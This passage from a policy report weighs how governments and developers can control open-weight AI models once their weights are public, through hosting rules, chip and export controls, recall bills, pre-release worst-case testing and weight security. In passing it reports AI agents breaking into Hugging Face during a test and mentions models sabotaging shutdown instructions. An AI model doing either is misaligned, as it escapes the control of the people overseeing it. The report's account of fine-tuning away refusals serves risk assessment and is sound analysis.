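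### What has to be ready before the first copy leaves?

Almost all of these measures have to be in place before release, because anyone who already has the weights can keep using them and ignore a better-protected version. Filtering and removable modules have to be in place before training begins. Tracing modified copies is the exception, because anyone with the original weights can start after release.

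How well a measure works also depends on who has the file. A careless holder uses the model unmodified or fine-tunes it for a harmless purpose. A moderately skilled holder can follow public instructions and rent a few chips. A well-resourced holder has specialists, plenty of computing power and money for data. The judgements below are rough because few published tests involve a well-resourced attacker.

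| Measure | When it must be ready | Careless holder | Moderately skilled holder | Well-resourced holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Before each delivery | Identifies the source of a leak | Probably survives ordinary fine-tuning | May remove it |
| Output watermark | Before release | Works if the holder leaves it on | Can avoid it | Can avoid it |
| Tracing of modified copies | Any time | Finds public copies | Finds many public copies | Misses private and probably distilled copies |
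| Tamper-resistant training | Before release | May preserve refusals | Little protection | Little protection |
| Data filtering | Before training | Keeps specialised knowledge out | Slows anyone without good data or documents | Adds cost and delay |
| Removable modules | Before training | Probably similar to filtering | Resisted small attacks in tests | Untested |
| Hardware lock with expiry | Before delivery, with suitable chips | Prevents unapproved use | Probably prevents it | May extract the weights |

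The difference between the last two kinds of holder can disappear quickly. Tse and colleagues point out that modifying the largest open-weight models takes computing power and expertise that most people lack. But if a well-resourced group trained a filtered model on the missing virology and uploaded the result, a moderately skilled holder would only have to download it.

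## Which controls still reach people who already hold a copy?

Anyone who holds a copy still needs a machine to run the model on. A business that uses it also needs customers, and anyone building a physical weapon needs chemicals or DNA. Governments can regulate all of these without getting the file back, and they can prosecute holders for what they do with the model.

### Websites and cloud services

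Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, by sending requests to a company that runs the weights on its own servers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer this service, from cloud giants such as Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI. Airbnb said it ran the few Chinese models it used only through approved US providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts. The share elsewhere is probably lower, because OpenRouter makes it easy to compare prices.

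A company that hosts a model has the same powers over its copy that Anthropic has over Claude. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should give up export controls that don't work and recognise that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. An essay in Lawfare mentions a harsher proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

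Websites that host model files can remove them, but this does little about existing copies, as Meta's attempt with LLaMA showed. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned image models that imitate real people, under pressure from the companies that processed its card payments. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them again. The payment companies could pressure Civitai because it depended on them for income, but they had no such influence over people who had saved the files.

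If every major host dropped a model, most businesses would switch to another one. So would most individuals, if they couldn't run it themselves.

### Memory, chips and rented machines

The main obstacle to running a large model at home is memory, because the machine needs quick access to all the weights. They take up

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion weights needs 15 GB, and one with a trillion weights needs 500 GB.

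Fifteen gigabytes fits on one graphics card of the kind people buy for games. Nvidia has sold such cards with 24 GB since 2020. Some of the remaining space is necessary, because a model also stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written. If it keeps 1,024 numbers per token in each of 48 layers, at two bytes per number, a text of 32,000 tokens takes up

1,024 × 48 × 2 × 32,000 ≈ 3.1 GB

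so the weights and the text together need about 18 GB.

The trillion-weight model needs at least seven of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 GB each, and manufacturers usually sell them in servers of eight. Few individuals can afford to buy a server, but anyone can rent the chips. At $3 to $4 per chip-hour, renting eight chips for a hundred hours costs $2,400 to $3,200, which many criminals can afford.

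A patient user can also manage with cheaper equipment. Many of the largest models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, had a trillion weights but used 32 billion at a time, or 16 GB at 4 bits. The machine has to read those 16 GB from memory for each token, which limits its speed:

tokens per second ≤ gigabytes read per second ÷ 16

In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory for about $9,500. Two linked together can hold the model with memory left over. Each reads its memory at about 819 GB per second, which caps output at about 51 tokens per second. Real speeds are lower, but still faster than most people read. This setup would be far too slow for a company with thousands of customers, and it would also slow down an automated cyberattack. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on one simulated attack, and generating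 that many at 51 per second would take more than three weeks.

Over longer periods, ordinary computers overtake almost any fixed limit on computing power, although hardware does not get cheaper every year. Memory prices, for example, rose steeply from late 2025 because AI data centres were buying so much of the supply. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of powerful computers, with a threshold for countries such as China and Russia that began at 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop computer as a supercomputer that the government classed as a weapon. Officials kept raising the threshold, which reached 190,000 million by 2002. A government that tried to register every machine able to run a dangerous model would have the same problem, made worse because small models improve each year.

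Rented machines are easier to supervise because the owner knows who is paying. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models, but it never finalized the rule. Running a model would be harder to police than training one. A few chips running a language model for a week look like thousands of other small jobs, and some chips can encrypt a customer's work so that even the cloud company can't inspect it. The company could still keep customer records, which would help investigators after an attack.

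### Bans on government and business use

A government can forbid its own staff to use a model and refuse to buy from companies that use it. AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) reports that some federal agencies and several US states had banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government devices by June 2025, when members of Congress introduced a broader bill that would have covered all AI systems controlled by foreign adversaries. Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* reports that Senator Tom Cotton later urged the Commerce Department to extend such a ban to government contractors.

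The most detailed proposal came in November 2026 from two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. After a seven-month investigation, they recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also wanted to bar recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on these models. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, the report made 12 recommendations, none of which had become law. The report did not establish that the companies it examined had suffered a cyberattack or leaked sensitive information because they used Chinese models.

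Procurement rules don't constrain criminals, because a ransomware gang doesn't sell to the government and has no reason to care which models government suppliers may use. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* argues that even a nationwide ban would do little to reduce cyber threats and could hurt defenders who rely on open models.

The reply is right about misuse, but Garbarino and Moolenaar were mainly worried about American companies that use Chinese models. In July the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) described the risk to companies that build these models into their products and into systems with sensitive information. If a model contained a hidden flaw, removing it from a power company's network would protect that network even if criminals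 kept their copies. A ban could also reduce future releases, since publishing weights is less attractive when large customers can't use them.

A ban can affect people who already have a product if the product depends on updates. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to American customers, and from that September the company could no longer send them updates. Antivirus software quickly loses its value without updates, so even people who kept the program had a good reason to replace it. An open-weight model keeps working without any contact with its developer, so a similar ban would not give people who hold a copy the same reason to replace it.

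Officials also have to know which model a product contains. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, but people who inspected its configuration files found that it was a version of DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Garbarino and Moolenaar therefore proposed an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and components inside each product. Companies that want government contracts would have a strong reason to fill it in honestly.

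A wider ban would also be harder to defend in court. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told CNBC that banning freely available models could violate the First Amendment and that he thought procurement rules were more workable. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes bans altogether, arguing that they weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

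### Export controls

The United States has applied export controls to copyable software before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Federal investigators investigated him for three years before prosecutors dropped the case without charging him. The rules did not apply to printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, took it to Europe and scanned it back into a computer.

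The controls had much more effect on companies. Netscape sold a version of its browser abroad with keys of only 40 bits, which have

2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

possible values. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 computers to search for one such key and found it in eight days. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and in 2000 the government let people publish encryption source code if they notified it. The weak keys lasted much longer than the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted them and that attackers could use this to read supposedly secure connections.

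Export controls delayed strong encryption for ordinary customers but didn't keep it from people who went looking for it. Most people who used encryption wanted to protect themselves, so its spread did a lot of good. The precedent shows how weak export rules are once a file is public, but not whether a developer should publish a dangerous model.

A federal appeals court held in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech, but it withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the dispute ended without a final ruling. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, which is hard to argue about the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway.

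In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced the first US controls written for model weights, which set licensing rules for some advanced closed models. The rules exempted published weights, including copies people already held. Gomes calls this exception a paradox because it left most open AI development outside the rules. The department moved to rescind the whole scheme that May.

China is now considering controls on suppliers. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The draft's technical thresholds for large models include two trillion weights, 10^26 calculations during training and a place among the world's top ten on relevant rankings, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The ministry said that access through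 websites and APIs would not be restricted. Beijing could therefore let Moonshot sell access to Kimi abroad while stopping it from publishing the weights.

The consultation ended on 15 November, but companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it isn't clear what counts as exporting a model, which doesn't have to be physically shipped across a border. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is above the two-trillion threshold, after registration had begun. Strict final rules could keep its successors off the public internet, but they would come too late to prevent the release of K3.1 Pro.

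Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The chips that run the largest models are an obvious candidate. Until recently, Chinese developers who could not buy restricted chips could rent them in other countries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address this. A week later, the department restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping China get advanced chips, and to six other companies in the region. Members of Congress want to go further and permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

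Export controls on chips can make it more expensive for a foreign laboratory or army to run a large model on thousands of chips. A small group needs far fewer, and someone in the United States can run a model with 30 billion weights on a graphics card from a local shop. Just Security notes that export controls on open models also do little about misuse inside the country.

Financial sanctions could also reach some American hosts. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were "on the table" for companies that stole American technology through distillation. Full sanctions on Moonshot would generally stop a large American host from signing the separate agreement that the Kimi K3.1 Pro licence requires, but a hobbyist who has the file doesn't need that agreement.

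### Can a government ban the file itself?

Countries do ban possession of some files. Most prohibit child sexual abuse images, and technology companies find many known ones automatically. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA for this in 2009. It reduces a picture to a short code, called a hash, that records the pattern of light and dark. Websites compare the hash of each upload with the hashes of known illegal images. Because the hash depends on this pattern and not on the exact data, PhotoDNA can still recognise a picture that someone has resized or slightly changed.

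The clearing house that receives such reports in the United States got 20.5 million in 2024. Police have used them to arrest offenders and rescue children, and automatic matching spares moderators from viewing the same pictures repeatedly. But the files still circulate despite a strict ban and good detection, as the number of reports shows. Most reports come from large online services, which don't see pictures that people keep on an encrypted drive at home. In 2021 Apple planned to check photos on iPhones before users uploaded them to its cloud storage, but it abandoned the idea the next year after security researchers warned that governments could make Apple search for other things.

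Altered copies of a model are harder to recognise than exact ones. An ordinary hash identifies an exact copy, but changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and quantisation changes almost every byte. A holder can also rearrange the weights without affecting the answers, because each layer contains many similar units whose order is arbitrary. If someone swaps two units and makes the matching swap in the numbers that connect them to the next layer, the model does the same calculation, but a program that compares the two files number by number could easily miss the match. Better tests can allow for reordering, but they have to read the weights, and anyone can prevent that by uploading the file in an encrypted archive.

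The companies that defended open weights in a July letter (Microsoft, 2026) concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". A test for detecting modified copies that tolerates more changes will also flag more legal models by mistake. According to the National Law Review, roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen family. If one Qwen model were illegal, a website could not delete every related model without removing a huge amount of harmless work. A moderator can judge whether a suspicious picture is illegal by looking at it, but would have to run a suspicious model and test what it can do.

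In February 2025 the UK government introduced a bill to make it an offence to possess, create or supply an AI model made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors could prove a model's purpose from its training pictures, the images it had produced or the owner's messages, without having to match the file with a list. The government later added a way for approved organisations to test models for this ability, since generating such an image is illegal even in a test.

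The offence is easy to justify because nobody has a legitimate need for a model built for that purpose. It does not cover a general image generator that could produce such pictures but has not been adapted to do so. Extending it to every model capable of serious harm would make it a crime for hospitals, universities and hobbyists to have a copy of models such as Kimi.

Under British terrorism law, it is an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The maximum sentence is fifteen years in prison, and courts have convicted people for downloading bomb manuals. But in 2009 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the offence does not cover everyday information merely because a terrorist could also use it. Possessing a general-purpose model would therefore probably not be an offence under this law, but possessing one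 trained on bomb manuals might be.

Possession offences mostly help police act against people they already suspect. If officers searching a suspect's home find a model adapted for making weapons, they can arrest the suspect before an attack without proving a detailed plan. But someone planning to die in an attack is unlikely to worry about a prison sentence, and police won't find a model on a computer they don't search.

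Officials can enforce laws against harmful uses without deciding which models are dangerous. Fraud, hacking and making child sexual abuse images are crimes whichever software the offender uses, as the prosecutions over Mirai showed. But police usually have to wait until someone commits or at least attempts a crime, which is reasonable when the harm is a single fake picture but terrible when it is a pandemic.

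### DNA orders and bomb ingredients

For biological and chemical weapons, governments can control materials instead. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order pieces of DNA from a company. The company can compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate laboratory. These checks work the same whether the customer got the idea from an open-weight model, a hosted one or a textbook.

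Several large DNA manufacturers agreed on common screening rules in 2009. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. A rule about researchers' purchases does not stop a company from selling unscreened DNA to other customers.

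The screening itself has been unreliable. In a test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which they carried out with the FBI's approval, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus that the researchers had disguised with simple tricks. The fragments were harmless by themselves. Even with much better screening, a persistent buyer could succeed somewhere. If 38 suppliers each caught a dangerous order 95% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would ship it is

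1 − 0.95^38 ≈ 86%

But the buyer would also leave about 36 refused orders, with delivery and payment details. If suppliers reported refusals to one authority, that authority could probably identify the buyer before the DNA arrived. Someone who searches 38 websites for a set of weights doesn't leave a similar record of refusals.

AI can also help people evade screening. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported using open-source protein design tools to create more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins. The variants differed enough from the originals that some screening programs missed many of them. The researchers worked with the programs' makers on an update before publishing the results. After the update, the programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The update resembles Microsoft's patch for EternalBlue, except that a few dozen DNA companies can install an update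 much faster than millions of computer owners can.

Making a biological weapon does not always require ordering DNA from a supplier. Some pathogens exist in nature or in laboratory freezers, and ricin comes from castor beans. Small machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory could also let users avoid suppliers' screening, unless manufacturers build screening into the machines.

The EU's limits on explosives precursors also apply regardless of where the buyer found the recipe. Their weakness is the exemption for people who need the chemicals for work. Before the EU had such rules, Anders Breivik set up a farming business in Norway and used it to buy six tonnes of fertiliser for the bomb he set off in Oslo in 2011. Reports of suspicious purchases also help only if someone has time to review them. Norway's security service had received Breivik's name from customs months before the attack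 because he had bought chemicals from a company in Poland, but nobody followed it up.

### Powers to order a recall or shutdown

Several laws and bills would let governments order an AI developer to withdraw a model. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

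The act does not explain how to recall an open-weight model. It defines recall only for AI systems, the finished products that contain models. Under that definition, a recall is a measure that aims to have users return the system, stop using it or disable it. Because this definition depends on the measure's aim, a provider might satisfy the Commission by making a serious attempt. Moonshot could take down its official page, ask other websites to remove their copies and write to companies that had signed its commercial licence. Neither Moonshot nor the Commission could find out who else had the file. National authorities can order businesses to stop using a risky AI system, but the act's duties for users don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

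The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act mainly concerns hosted models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would require large companies to keep the ability to block users, reduce a model's computing power or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps in an emergency, for example if a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, or if unintended behaviour caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

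The bill applies only to models that would take more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and only to companies that offer such a model to outside users from their own servers and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A large cloud company hosting an expensive open-weight model might meet those tests, but personal, academic and non-commercial users are exempt. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights for investigators to examine, rather than delete them.

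Even for hosted models, the bill might miss the kind of incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, on a system offered to customers, whereas the Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to stop an intrusion immediately with such a law. He also feared that companies would do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety. As of 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

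The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would permanently ban AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual tasks or could destroy humanity, and temporarily halt work on some less advanced ones. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

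This bill could apply to holders as well as developers, because it forbids people to acquire or distribute the banned systems. Individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, even if they didn't work for an AI company. That threat would give American websites and businesses a strong reason to delete a banned model, and police could seize any copies they found. But the law would not help police find a copy on a private computer or remove one from a server in a country that refused to cooperate. The bill also calls for international agreements, but those would depend on governments that may want the same systems for themselves.

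The Sanders–Casar bill is still in committee too. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before then. If it fails, he can reintroduce it in the next House, which his party will control.

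## What should be done before weights get out, if they cannot be recalled?

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it can test them, limit who uses them or decide not to release them. It loses all of these options once the weights are published, and most of them if the weights are stolen. Economists have studied irreversible decisions since the 1970s, usually ones about forests and rivers, and their reasoning also applies to model weights.

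### What is waiting worth?

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published analyses of projects that nobody can undo, such as logging an ancient forest. A planner who preserves the forest can still log it after learning more about its value, so preserving it may be the better choice even if logging looks slightly better on average costs and benefits. Economists call the extra value of being able to decide later "option value". It matters only if the action is hard to reverse and the planner will learn something by waiting that could change the decision.

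An invented example shows how this works for weights. Suppose that a developer thinks its new model has a 10% chance of being seriously harmful. If the model is safe, publishing it now brings benefits worth 10, in whatever unit one likes. If it is harmful, publishing it costs 60, or only 5 if the developer can recall it. The expected value of publishing now is

with recall: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5

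without recall: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

The developer could instead spend a year testing the model. That reduces the benefits of a safe model to 8, because people get it later. If the tests are certain to expose a harmful model, the developer never publishes one. If they reveal nothing, it publishes whatever it has, a year late. Without recall, waiting is worth

tests that reveal the harm: 0.9 × 8 = 7.2

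tests that reveal nothing: 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 60 = 1.2

A developer that could recall the model should publish now, because that is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 7.2. If the developer cannot recall it, publishing now is worth 3. Waiting is then worth 1.2 + 6d, where d is the probability that the tests catch a harmful model, assuming they never flag a safe one as harmful. The developer should wait if d is above 0.3, so the tests can be imperfect, but it should publish now if they are useless.

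Whether to wait also depends on the chance of harm. With perfect tests, a developer should wait if that chance is above about 3% when it cannot recall the model, or above about 29% when it can. Many models are far too weak to do this much damage, so irreversibility is not a reason to delay every release. Nobody knows the right numbers for the most capable models, and people who disagree about open weights would often put very different ones into the formula.

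### What if someone else publishes an equal model?

The example assumes that the harm happens only if this developer publishes. Suppose instead that another company has a probability r of publishing an equally dangerous model soon, whatever the first one does. With perfect tests, waiting is then worth

7.2 − 6r

which is less than 3 if r is above 0.7. If the other release is certain, waiting is worth only 1.2, because the developer discovers the danger but cannot prevent it. The formula is a little too gloomy about waiting. It ignores the benefits of the other company's model, and it gives no credit for a delay that defenders can use, as they used the months when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

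Companies also influence one another's decisions. If five companies each publish their weights because they expect one of the others to, all five will publish, even if each would have preferred that nobody did.

Chinese companies have recently become less likely to publish their model weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. On 3 December, DeepSeek published conditions under which it would withhold its most capable model weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

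American policy may also be slowing releases. One source quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) said new limits on renting advanced chips abroad could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5, originally due in November, into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all access to overseas computing power.

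Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing model weights altogether. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because they did not block their release. Governments can therefore change r through export rules and agreements with each other. But restraint in China alone would not be enough, because American companies also publish capable models.

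### Testing a model as an attacker would use it

Developers learn little about an open release by testing the model that customers see, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals and train the model further. Developers have to try both themselves before releasing the weights.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous the model could be made. Eric Wallace and colleagues described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained the model to stop refusing and then to become as good as possible at dangerous work, which they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they rewarded it for solving tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on security exercises in which it had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text.

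The altered model still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but not much more capable. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This test is much harder than checking whether a model refuses, since few attackers have OpenAI's researchers and training methods. But an attacker has years to try and can use methods that nobody knew at the time of the test. Z.ai later got all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 from further training on the same base model. A developer therefore needs to leave a margin between what its testers achieve and what it would consider dangerous.

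The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose that testers try an attack 100 times and always fail. If the true success rate were 3%, they would still see no success with probability

0.97^100 ≈ 5%

so the test does not rule out a rate of almost 3%. An attacker who runs the model 1,000 times at that rate can expect about 30 successes. A hosted provider that missed the problem could fix it after the first few, but someone who published the weights could not.

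DeepSeek's new policy treats publishing a model's weights as a separate decision from offering the model on its own servers. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), DeepSeek plans to test models it is considering releasing for download without the protective filters used in its online service. This is closer to the conditions of someone who has downloaded the weights, but it is still an easier test to pass than one that includes malicious fine-tuning, because a model without filters may still refuse harmful requests.

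Inc. Russia describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each kind of risk. An L1 model is weaker than the best open-weight models, and DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary checks. An L2 model equals or beats the best open-weight models but trails the best hosted ones, so it needs a further assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. An L3 model matches the best hosted models in at least one dangerous area. DeepSeek must show that it has a sufficient margin of safety, and if it can't, it may delay releasing the weights, replace the model or limit some of its abilities.

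### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also learn from a partial release. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to write fake news and spam. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, came out in November.

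Outside researchers used the nine months to study the risk. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 they gave the next-largest version. Another group fine-tuned GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and published the full model.

By then the full model was no longer the only one of its size. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Their release made OpenAI's delay largely pointless after six months. Copying a leading model today would cost far more, so withholding one should usually gain at least a few months.

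GPT-2's release is weak evidence that staged release prevents disasters, because the model turned out not to be very dangerous. It shows that early stages can provide useful information about later ones, though they provide less if a dangerous ability appears only in the largest version.

Developers now more often offer a model through an API before publishing its weights. Moonshot waited twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3. During the wait, a developer can see what people try to do with the model and can still decide not to publish the weights. Two weeks may be enough to notice a common problem, but not an attack that takes months to prepare. A careful criminal would also avoid being noticed by waiting for the weights.

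### Giving different users different access

Under tiered access, a developer gives trusted users access to model capabilities that it withholds from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It can also let outside researchers look for dangers by fine-tuning a model or examining its internal calculations on the developer's servers, without giving them the weights. These controls work only while the weights stay with the developer, as the LLaMA leak showed.

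Tiered access also requires someone to decide who deserves trust. Large companies and government agencies can usually prove that they are legitimate, but an unpaid programmer who maintains important software may find it much harder. A provider's government may also forbid it from admitting foreign users.

### Keeping unreleased weights from thieves

A developer that delays a release gains nothing if someone steals the weights in the meantime. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 ways to attack the systems that hold a model. They also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attackers it should usually stop.

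| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and many insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
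| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely guarded systems, giving few employees access to them, and making other software use the model through a narrow interface that prevents copying. They did not think any company could reach SL5 soon, and expected it to take years of work and help from national security agencies.

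A company can make weights harder to steal by limiting how fast its servers send data out, because the weights are much larger than the answers customers receive. If a hosted model took up 1.4 terabytes and its servers could send at most one megabyte per second, copying the weights over that connection would take about 16 days, which would give the company time to notice. At roughly four bytes per token, the same connection could still carry 250,000 tokens per second to customers. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way. The limit does not stop an employee who can carry the weights out of the building on a disk.

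Companies have mostly aimed at the middle of RAND's scale. Anthropic intended its May 2025 measures to stop criminals and most other attackers outside government, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. A 2025 framework on the website of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, sets SL3 as the minimum for unreleased weights, with stronger security as the risk grows. No leading developer seems to have shown publicly that it meets SL4. A company may therefore be able to protect its weights from criminals but not from an intelligence service. Such a theft would probably not put the weights on the internet, because a government has good reason to keep a valuable stolen model to itself.

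Secure servers do not prevent distillation either. According to VOA, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's improvements came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's design.

### How much evidence should it take to withhold a model?

The dispute is mostly about how much evidence should justify withholding a model's weights, and who should have to provide it. Few people involved want to ban all open weights or to publish every model.

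Seger and colleagues urged caution in 2023. Open-source software often becomes safer because anyone can find a flaw and the developers can then send out a repair. They argued that this works less well for highly capable models, whose flaws are harder to repair. They also considered each aim of openness separately. To allow outside scrutiny, a developer can give researchers special access. To spread the benefits or the power to make decisions, it can share profits or let the public help govern the model. But unlike published weights, these substitutes depend on the developer's continued cooperation.

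Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied to such warnings in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They accepted that developers cannot withdraw open models, but objected that many studies of the danger did not measure marginal risk, the harm that an open model adds to what people can already do with hosted models, search engines and other tools. The paper recommends that analysts name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show how much risk the model adds, and assess how easily society could defend itself against that added risk.

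When they applied this method to earlier research, they found most of it incomplete. Studies of biological weapons, for example, had not shown that people could learn more from open models than from the internet. The evidence was much stronger for fake sexual images, which open image models had made far easier to produce. The method is still useful, though the answers for biology and hacking may have changed as models improved.

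Marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase. Suppose that each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% compared with the one before. None of them looks alarming, but together they raise it by

1.05^10 − 1 ≈ 63%

DeepSeek's levels have this problem, because a model can drop from L2 to L1 when another company publishes a more dangerous one. A comparison with a fixed year would show the total, but it would also block some releases that add almost nothing to what people already have.

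In 2024, NTIA recommended that the US government not restrict open weights for now, because the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It proposed that officials collect evidence, compare it with preset thresholds, and act if a model crossed them. The government could then restrict later models, but it could not recall the model that crossed the threshold if its weights were already public. The policy therefore works only if officials can test that model before publication, or if the danger shows up earlier in a hosted model. So far, the lag between hosted and open-weight models has usually provided such a warning.

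### The dispute of July 2026

The argument intensified after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes Kimi K3 as the trigger for an industry campaign. At the time, the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open-weight models.

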